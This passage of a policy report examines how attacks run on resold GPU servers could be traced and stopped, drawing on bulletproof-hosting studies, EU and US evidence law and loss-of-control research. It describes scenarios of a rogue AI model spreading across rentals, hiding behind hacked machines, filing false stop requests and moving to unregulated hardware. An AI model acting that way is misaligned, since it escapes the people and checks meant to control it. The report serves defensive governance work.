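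A more cautious version of the software then flagged 39,000 blocks across 3,200 networks. Alrwais and colleagues checked 20 of these at random and found one mistake. They warn that their list is incomplete and possibly biased. But a simpler check also suggests that blocking a few notorious networks would have helped little, because only 50 of 30,000 blacklisted internet addresses belonged to networks with a bad enough record to count as bulletproof.

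Alrwais and colleagues also tried to become resellers. They applied to two hosting companies with a false name and address and a working phone number. One company checked the number by text message, and the other made a call that was mostly a sales pitch. Within days, they had servers from both, for $79 and $215 a month.

Many cheaper providers had also largely left complaints to their resellers, according to Alrwais and colleagues. This is sensible if the reseller is honest, because the reseller knows the customer. But a reseller working for criminals learns from the hospital's complaint which server the hospital has noticed, and can move the attacker elsewhere before anybody else acts.

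In three of the researchers' purchases from bulletproof hosts, the seller gave them new addresses after the old ones appeared on blacklists. Web domains that moved between malicious address blocks stayed online for an average of 6.7 months. That average covers only domains that moved, so it reflects what a determined customer could achieve more than what a typical one did. Most domains on the flagged blocks lasted only about a day.

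### Inside a marketplace for abusive servers

Dutch and Thai police shut down a company called MaxiDed in May 2018 and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed seven years of the company's orders, payments and rentals, and checked them against outside payment data and a police wiretap that had run for more than two years. The wiretap makes the data more trustworthy, and its length shows how long the police can take to close an intermediary.

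MaxiDed was a marketplace where fourteen outside merchants offered servers, mostly ones they could rent from ordinary hosting companies. The merchants marked which kinds of abuse they would tolerate. Customers didn't know that the merchants existed. The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abusive servers sold, but merchants could turn to hundreds of others if those fifteen became stricter.

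Noroozian and colleagues looked up 220 of the servers in Whois, chosen from hosting companies likely to keep good records. For 76% of the servers, Whois listed the hosting company but no customer. None of the records mentioned MaxiDed. A victim could therefore have complained to the hosting company but not found the marketplace from the server's address.

MaxiDed grouped its servers by the kinds of abuse it allowed on them, and hosting companies ended at most 23% of the rentals in any group early. They ended 15% of rentals early for servers sold for scanning the internet, which is probably the use closest to an attacker looking for a way into a hospital. Customers who planned the riskiest activity, sending traffic with a false source address, typically paid for only a month at a time. When a hosting company shut down one of these servers, the customer typically lost the last six days they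 had paid for.

These figures don't show how long a hosting company took to answer a complaint. For ethical reasons, Noroozian and colleagues chose not to analyse MaxiDed's messages, so the study doesn't show whether or when victims complained. Some servers may have stayed online because their customers did nothing that anyone noticed. The results do suggest that most customers could expect to use an abusive server for the whole period they had paid for.

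An intermediary could also undo a stop. In one published conversation, a hosting company or carrier had blocked a customer's address, and MaxiDed's staff assigned the customer a new one. In another, they offered to switch a suspended server back on for a $300 "abuse fee". If the neocloud in the example cuts off one address and leaves the rest to a dishonest broker, the broker would probably restore the customer's access in a similar way.

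### Official advice since 2025

CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance by the US cybersecurity agency and eight partners in six countries, warns that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell servers from legitimate companies that may not know. Blocking a whole network can therefore cut off innocent customers, and it may not stop the criminals, who can get a new network number from an internet registry in two to five business days and move their addresses to it.

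CISA recommends blocking individual addresses or ranges where possible, recording why each block exists and removing it when a legitimate customer takes over the address. It also suggests that internet providers agree on a code of conduct under which they could, for example, block a network's malicious addresses for 90 days, ask its operator whether the abusive customers have gone and repeat the block if nothing has changed. This could put real pressure on a careless provider over a few months, but someone at the provider still needs to answer urgent calls at night and on weekends.

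CISA also advises providers to check new customers. Providers normally send the customer a code to type in, but CISA suggests having the customer send the code to the provider, because some contact details can receive messages but not send them. This costs almost nothing and makes it a little more likely that somebody will reply when the provider forwards an urgent complaint.

### Why GPUs may be easier or harder to deal with

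MaxiDed's staff knowingly helped criminals. Most GPU resellers would probably stop an attack if they knew about it, so the web-hosting figures may be too pessimistic for them. If a legitimate broker has no night staff, a phone number and a small support contract could largely solve the problem.

GPUs are also much more expensive to replace. MaxiDed's customers paid a median of $146 a month for a physical server on which the company allowed abuse, and many treated their servers as disposable. An eight-GPU H100 server at $2.80 per GPU-hour costs about $16,100 for 30 days, or about 110 times as much. Moving takes longer too. Downloading the 1.4 terabytes of weights for Kimi K3 takes about 19 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, whereas a phishing page can move in seconds.

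In other ways, a GPU job is harder to stop. A phishing page needs an address that victims can visit, so anyone who receives a complaint can open the page and see the fraud. A model that attacks other computers only has to send traffic out, and can route it through hacked machines elsewhere. The hospital would then see the address of a hacked machine, perhaps a small shop's web server, and the search for the GPU would start one step further away. The times in the four-way example don't include that step.

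The web-hosting data are also old. MaxiDed closed in 2018, before GPU marketplaces became common and before AI agents could rent servers on their own. I trust these studies on how a chain of resellers hides a customer, but not for response times to reports about GPU jobs.

 

### Eight hours for a name in the EU

When a company won't give police a name voluntarily, they need a legal way to demand it. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark, according to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*. It lets authorities in one member state send an order to a service provider's representative in another without first going through that country's government.

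A provider normally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) defines an emergency as an imminent threat to somebody's life, physical integrity or safety. An attack on critical infrastructure counts if it would create such a threat. The attack on the hospital would probably qualify if it endangered patients, but quietly copying old invoices might not.

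A public prosecutor can order a provider to hand over a customer's name and contact details. A judge has to issue or approve orders for most traffic records and for the contents of messages or files. Orders are available only in criminal proceedings. The eight hours begin only after a case has been opened and the order signed.

The deadline applies to each provider separately. If the host names a marketplace and the marketplace names a reseller, the authority needs three orders. Even if it issued each one instantly, the three providers could legally take a total of 24 hours in an emergency and 30 days otherwise. A provider can also object that it doesn't have the information, which would be true of a host that knows only the marketplace.

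These delays can last longer than the reseller keeps its records. If it deletes its logs after a week, an order that arrives on day 20 will be too late to obtain them. According to Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026), an authority can send a preservation order, which a provider must follow immediately and which protects the data for at least 60 days. But the authority can't send one until it knows that the reseller exists.

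### GPU companies the EU rules may miss

The regulation may not cover every GPU rental. A companion directive requires providers to name a representative in the EU. It covers hosting and cloud computing only if storing data is a defining part of the service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Transposition period concludes for Directive (EU) 2023/1544*. A virtual machine with a permanent disk seems to qualify. A container that runs for an hour and keeps no data afterwards is harder to classify, and a provider could argue that it sells computation rather than storage.

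A provider outside the EU is covered if it has a significant number of users in a member state or aims its services at one. A hobbyist in Canada who rents out one server on Vast.ai may meet neither condition. Salgado and colleagues note that nobody tells providers in advance that they are covered, so a small foreign host might first find out when it receives an order.

Financial services are excluded. This could be a serious gap in a GPU case, because the bank that issued the customer's card may hold their verified name. The police would need a different legal procedure to get it.

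Some authorities may not know where to send an order. On 27 March 2026, the European Commission wrote to 22 member states that had not fully reported how they were putting the directive into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU’s E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). If a provider has no representative yet, an authority can send an emergency order to any other office the provider has in the EU. That helps with a large cloud company but not with a broker whose only office is in Singapore.

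Providers that ignore orders risk fines of up to 2% of their worldwide annual turnover. This gives a large neocloud a strong reason to staff an abuse desk at night, but a new reseller with hardly any revenue has much less to lose.

### Emergency disclosure in the United States

The US Stored Communications Act lets a provider give the government customer records or the contents of communications without waiting for a court order if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury. The law covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, so it fits GPU rental better than the EU's wording does.

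The provider may also refuse, because it has no duty to disclose and so faces no eight-hour deadline. A cooperative company can name a customer within minutes, while one worried about its customers' privacy can insist on a subpoena or court order. In the meantime, the government can require the provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the requirement once.

The Act also lets providers give private parties records other than the contents of communications, so it wouldn't stop a US cloud provider from giving the hospital the customer's name directly, although a contract or a privacy law elsewhere might. Staff still have to verify urgent requests, because criminals have obtained personal data by sending fake emergency requests from hacked police email accounts. A company that skips verification to save ten minutes could give a stalker somebody's home address.

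### Can anyone order a job stopped?

The EU and US rules above are about data. A judge can use the e-Evidence Regulation to learn who rented a server or to preserve its logs, but not to have the server turned off. A preservation order can make it harder to stop a job, because deleting the container may destroy data the provider has to keep. This is another reason for a host to block the traffic first.

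In the regulation's opening paragraphs, published by the Council of the EU (2023), EU lawmakers wrote that the speed of cyber-attacks "can sometimes overwhelm current procedures", so they set out to speed up the exchange of evidence.

Police and courts can also stop a machine, using powers that weren't designed for AI. Police with a warrant can seize a server, which ends the jobs on it, and courts can order companies to act. In 2011, Microsoft used a US court order to have servers seized from several hosting companies. The servers ran the Rustock botnet, a large network of hacked computers that sent spam. Seizures like this need lawyers, evidence and preparation, so they suit a long-running problem better than an attack that started an hour ago. A court's order may also have no force against a host in another country.

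The EU's Digital Services Act provides for orders requiring hosting companies to act against specific illegal content, but these orders are poorly suited to stopping a running program. An authority could argue that malicious code stored on a server is illegal content. A general-purpose open model, however, is legal in itself, and only what it is doing breaks the law.

Heim and colleagues point to airlines as a possible model for computing providers. Airlines must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and they don't have to ask a court about each passenger. A similar duty could require a host to disable a model that was spreading like a computer worm, but this is a proposal and not existing law. A host may also have only a container and the name of a marketplace to identify the user by, whereas an airline can check a passport at the gate.

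For now, the fastest way to stop a job will nearly always be for a company or host to do it voluntarily. A company's terms usually allow it to suspend a customer for illegal use, and a host doesn't need a court's permission to protect its own network. The law matters when a company refuses, can't be reached or fears that an innocent customer will sue. A rule protecting hosts from damages when they stop a job in good faith might save more time in an emergency than a new power to order them to stop it, but it would also give innocent customers less protection against careless hosts.

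## Proposals for passing identity and stop requests along the chain

An attack can continue for hours because a host fears a claim for damages or because nobody can reach a broker at night. Changes to contracts, software and law could remove much of this delay. Published research supports some of these changes, and a few companies' terms already contain parts of others. The rest are inferred from how GPU rentals work.

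### What plans for a runaway AI ask of compute companies

Researchers use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Since 2025, they have published several plans for such an emergency, mostly addressed to AI developers and governments.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) ask developers to set clear escalation steps and rehearse them regularly. They also ask governments to share more information and track computing resources. Their summary doesn't mention resellers or marketplaces.

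*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. A developer could report a stolen copy of its model running on a broker's server but could not switch it off.

The plan closest to the hospital's problem is in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which proposes tracing a rogue AI to its hardware, for example through an internet address, and strengthening identity checks at cloud companies. In the optimistic case, the AI has spread to only a few data centres that are easy to find and shut down, but Barnett and colleagues warn that tracing could also be "effectively impossible". They don't discuss resellers or marketplaces, so their plan doesn't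 explain how to get from an internet address to the customer.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses by severity. The mildest class disrupts at most a single data centre. The next includes shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, and the most severe includes cutting off power. Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that an emergency would require restricting only two or three data centres. Rentals make such an emergency more plausible, since a model could rent one server from each of five hosts. Stopping those five servers would be enough, but somebody would have to coordinate the hosts.

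*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends playbooks that tell each organisation how to respond according to its place in the AI supply chain, and ranks this recommendation third for cost-effectiveness. Its examples cover AI providers, companies that use AI and victims of attacks, so a GPU host or broker would need separate instructions.

An amendment proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would allow regulations that let a minister shut down data centres, or "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre", in an emergency. The campaign group Control AI backs it, according to Computer Weekly, and ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* reports a similar proposal in the House of Lords. A-Team Insight reported that the government had not endorsed Sobel's amendment at the time, and noted that an application spread over several sites may keep running after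 one closes. With a resold GPU, it also isn't clear that a job belonging to the data centre's customer's customer is "used or deployed" by the data centre, so the minister might have to close the whole building.

### Contract terms that every reseller repeats

A flow-down clause requires a company to put the duties it has accepted into its own contracts with the next company in the chain. The neocloud in the resale example could require the larger cloud to verify its customers, keep their records for a year after each rental and stop a job within an hour of a verified request. The larger cloud would then have to require the same of the broker, and the broker would have to require it of anyone who resold its servers.

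The 2024 US proposal would have imposed similar identity duties on foreign resellers. The duty to act on stop requests is an inference. SF Compute and TensorDock forbid customers to resell, which avoids the issue only if customers obey.

The November 2026 US rule already makes suppliers pass some duties to the next company. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must give the recipient a notice stating who would have to obtain one later, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). In the same notice, they must tell the recipient to follow the agency's know-your-customer guidance, according to the National Law Review. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some data centres may have to amend their contracts with customers, who may then have to do the same with their own customers. Companies already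 rewriting these contracts could add a stop clause at little extra cost.

A flow-down clause is hard to enforce two links away. The neocloud has no contract with the broker, so if the broker ignores a request, the neocloud may have to threaten its own largest customer. Reserving a direct right to suspend the affected servers would work better. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, warn that rules without verification invite secret evasion. To test the broker, the neocloud could rent a server from it through an ordinary account and ask it to trace that server. This would expose careless record-keeping, but a broker that works with criminals might still pass.

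### One job number from the customer to the machine

Each company in the chain may file the same rental under a different number. The broker could instead create one random number when the translation company orders a server, and pass it to the larger cloud and the neocloud. The number would begin with a code identifying the broker, so the neocloud could call the broker directly.

Under the times assumed earlier for the resale chain, skipping the larger cloud would cut the time to find the customer and stop the job from eight hours to six. If each company has an 80% chance of answering, the chance of getting a name would rise from 51% to 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

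A shared number also helps stop a job that restarts on another server, because the broker can use the number to delete the job from its scheduler.

Akash already has part of this system, because labels on the host's machine can be traced to a lease and a wallet. That resellers could use it too is an inference. Bare metal would be the hardest case, since the neocloud sees only a server. The broker would have to keep telling the neocloud which job numbers were on each server. If 40 customers shared a server, the neocloud would find 40 job numbers and still need the broker to identify the right one.

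The broker should use a new number for every rental, because a permanent one would let hosts follow a customer from machine to machine. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tracking the chips themselves, with a global registry and records of who has had each one. This could help to find a GPU's owner but not the customer using it, because the same GPU may run ten customers' jobs in a day.

### An emergency contact at every company

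Every company in the chain could publish a phone number staffed day and night. Whoever answers would need permission to stop a job, or the caller would have to wait again. This proposal is an inference from the long delay in reaching the broker. A large neocloud may already have such a phone line.

Keeping one person on duty around the clock for a year takes 8,736 hours (168 hours a week for 52 weeks). At an assumed $40 an hour, that costs about $349,000, far too much for a small broker. If a hundred brokers shared the service, each would pay about $3,500. A reseller that keeps 62 cents per GPU-hour would earn that by renting out one eight-GPU server for 29 days.

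A shared desk would need access to a hundred companies' control planes, so anyone who broke into it could interrupt thousands of customers' jobs. The brokers could reduce this risk by letting the desk block a job's traffic but not delete the job or read its data.

A hobbyist host can't reasonably answer calls at any hour. The marketplace could answer them instead if the host gives its data centre or internet provider the marketplace's emergency number. On Akash there may be no company to take the call, so the host would have to pay for an answering service or accept that its provider might disconnect the machine overnight.

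### Letting the host stop the attack before asking

A marketplace could let a host cut one job's network connection as soon as the host confirms a complaint in its own traffic records. The host would leave the container in place and report what it did, and its reliability score would not drop. TensorDock's exception for security systems that disconnect malicious traffic is a limited version of this.

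A simple inequality shows when a cut makes sense:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the complaint is genuine, H is the damage the attack would do while the host waited, and C is the cost of interrupting an innocent customer. If C is $100 and H is $10,000, a chance of about 1% justifies interrupting the customer. But a host that risks a penalty won't act on this calculation alone.

A dishonest host might report a fake attack to get rid of a customer when GPU prices rise. The marketplace could remove most of this temptation by withholding payment for the interrupted hours and keeping the GPU off the market until it decides the case.

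The marketplace also has to decide when to restore the connection. Gruetzemacher recommends "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as AI systems that trigger each other too quickly for people to intervene. The breakers trip automatically and reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. If an AI system is actively resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends keeping restrictions in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

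Cutting the connection for two hours and then restoring it automatically would therefore suit a coding agent stuck in a loop, but a rogue model would resume its attack. For a confirmed attack, the connection should stay off until the marketplace decides whether to restore it. That rule is reasonable for one container, but if it covered all 128 of the neocloud's servers, anyone who could overwhelm its abuse desk with complaints might keep 1,024 GPUs offline.

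### Identity in escrow

Identity escrow would let a broker hide its customer list from its supplier. An independent firm would verify the translation company's identity and store its name in encrypted form. The broker would receive only a reference, which it could attach to the job number. The independent firm would release the name only under set conditions, such as a court order or a confirmed emergency.

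The firm could also divide the key that unlocks the name among three holders, perhaps itself, a court and a privacy regulator, so that any two could open the record together. One method treats the key as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, while one point alone reveals nothing about the key because infinitely many lines pass through it.

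If each holder has a 5% chance of leaking its share, independently of the others, the chance that at least two leak is about 0.7%. If each has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, at least two will do so about 90% of the time. Requiring two of three holders would therefore be safer than trusting one and more likely to work within an hour.

The idea of using escrow for GPU rentals is an inference, although sellers already leave passport images with specialist verification firms. Escrow could give investigators a list of all the jobs one customer has placed through different brokers, which no company in a resale chain has. It wouldn't stop those jobs or reveal who was behind a stolen identity.

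On Akash, hosts could limit their bids to orders from wallets with an escrow reference. Barnett and colleagues mention a less intrusive check called proof of humanity, which shows that a person is behind an account without necessarily revealing who. It could prevent an AI agent from opening an account alone, though the agent might pay somebody to do it. Barnett and colleagues also suggest publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems.

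### Checks that begin at a certain size

The 2023 proposal by Egan and Heim covers only customers large enough to develop the most advanced models. A check meant to catch runaway copies of a strong open model would have to start at about eight GPUs. Measuring memory would also make more sense than counting total calculations.

An attacker could try to avoid the check by splitting 24 GPUs into twelve rentals of two. But the GPUs running one copy of a large model constantly exchange data, and the model would be very slow if they did so over the internet. Splitting works much better with smaller models that fit on two GPUs.

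Heim and Egan recommend that cloud companies also share information about customers approaching a threshold. Because competitors that exchange customer details may break antitrust law, Heim and Egan suggest that companies send some of their data only to the government. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting a limit on computing power when a model matches the performance of earlier models with less computing power. A limit on memory could be adjusted in the same way, but each reduction would subject more harmless customers to the check.

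### Practice drills

A drill would show whether any of these measures work. A tester could rent a server through a broker, run a harmless program that contacts a test network, and then complain to the neocloud as if that network belonged to a hospital. The tester would measure how long it took to cut the traffic, delete the job and find the customer's name, and would also record how many other customers lost service and whether the job started again.

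Published exercises have mostly tested decisions by governments. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) mentions two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. These revealed a gap in people's understanding of what a loss of control could lead to. RAND simulates meetings at which senior US officials recommend a response to an AI crisis. Drills on a chain of GPU companies would test whether an official's instruction reaches the right machine, but the idea of running them is this report's inference.

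A company would need many drills to prove it was reliable. If it handled only 95% of complaints correctly, it would still have about a 36% chance of passing 20 drills in a row (0.95²⁰). It would take 59 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Even a few drills could reveal a wrong phone number or a missing record. The tester should hold some drills at night without warning, because a company will probably answer a call it expects during working hours.

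### Trying the proposals on the earlier attack

In the resale example, the neocloud, the larger cloud and the broker together took eight hours to stop the job and name the customer. The table shows how much time four changes would save if all three companies adopted them. The new times are assumptions too.

| Change | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Every company answers within 15 minutes | 240 minutes |
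| Staff have authority in advance and decide within 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| The larger cloud and broker accept the neocloud's verification after a 5-minute check | 50 minutes |
| A shared job number reduces each search to 2 minutes | 34 minutes |
| **Total** | **384 minutes** |

The search would then take 96 minutes instead of 480. More than 60% of the time saved comes from answering the phone, which requires no new technology.

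For a small host on a marketplace, the data centre could call the marketplace's emergency desk directly. If the data centre took an hour and the marketplace 75 minutes, the job would stop and the renter's name would be available after two and a quarter hours, compared with three and five hours respectively before. On Akash, a host that answered within 15 minutes could also stop the job in that time, but a renter with a private wallet might remain anonymous.

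| Proposal | Basis | Small host | Resale with three contracts | Token network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-down terms | Draft US rule for identity; inference for stops | The marketplace can impose them | Useful until one reseller ignores them | No company may have signed the renter |
| Job number | Partly exists on Akash; otherwise inference | Easy to add to the marketplace's software | Difficult on bare metal | Leads to a wallet, not a name |
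| Emergency contact | Inference | The marketplace can answer for the host | Saves the most time | Depends on each host |
| Host authority | Partly in TensorDock's terms; otherwise inference | Removes the fear of penalties | The neocloud can cut a server but not one shared slot | The host can already act, but the renter can move |
| Identity escrow | Inference | The marketplace keeps a reference | Protects the broker's customer list | Works only if hosts demand it |
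| Checks by size | Published for very large users; inference for small ones | Misses small rentals | Needs the broker's figures for each customer | A renter can use several wallets |
| Drills | Published for governments and developers; inference here | The marketplace can run them | Show which company fails to respond | Anyone can test, but nobody has to fix the faults |

### Privacy and cost

All the identity proposals create records that somebody could steal or misuse. A person researching a sensitive medical question has good reason not to want a broker, a cloud company and a verification firm to keep traces of the work. Escrow and changing job numbers reduce this risk, and none of the proposals requires anyone to record what a job contains. But keeping records for a year still puts honest customers at greater risk than keeping them for a week, so the law should also require companies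 to delete them on time.

Small firms would find the work more expensive than large firms would. Heim and colleagues expect their own scheme to have only a limited effect on competition, because it covers providers and customers at the largest scale. That reasoning doesn't apply to rules that reach a broker with 16 servers. Sharing a night desk and letting small hosts rely on the marketplace's checks would help. I would start with the phone number, since a broker could provide it without collecting new information about its customers.

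### False and malicious stop requests

A system that stops jobs faster would also let a company harm a competitor faster through false complaints. The company could present ordinary visits from the competitor's web-search program as an attack, and the host would find matching connections in its records. A rogue AI could also send false complaints, perhaps to shut down a program that was looking for it.

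Suppose hosts receive 1,000 stop requests, of which 50 are genuine. If a traffic check confirms 90% of the genuine requests and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, hosts will cut off 45 attackers and about 48 innocent customers. If they also call back on an independently verified phone number, and the calls expose 80% of the remaining false requests, they will cut off about ten innocent customers.

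Some mistakes would remain, which is another reason to block traffic before deleting anything. The customer should also be able to appeal to a person at any hour. These safeguards take a few minutes and would make customers more willing to accept a fast stop.

### Misuse by governments and movement outside the rules

A government could call a dissident's website an attack and use the same system to find its owner and shut it down. Dividing an escrow key among several holders offers little protection if the government controls them all. Placing the holders in different countries would be safer, but they might disagree about what counts as an emergency. In countries with independent courts, it would also help to keep a public record of government stop requests and have a court review each one soon afterward. Elsewhere, the risk of abuse is a strong argument against keeping verified names at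 all. Emergency contacts and host authority carry less risk because they work without a name, though a government could still use them to silence people.

Stricter rules in one country could also drive customers elsewhere, and Heim and Egan warn that cloud companies may move business to foreign entities. Chip sellers could help, because operators abroad that need new GPUs have a reason to accept their terms.

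This leverage is weak against hosts who already own their GPUs, and weakest against people with gaming PCs. Barnett and colleagues consider controls at data centres technically ready, but they say monitoring of consumer hardware does not even have working prototypes. Users of large models would still have a reason to stay in data centres, but a small model could move to a network outside the rules, where only the GPU's renter, the host or the host's internet provider could stop it.
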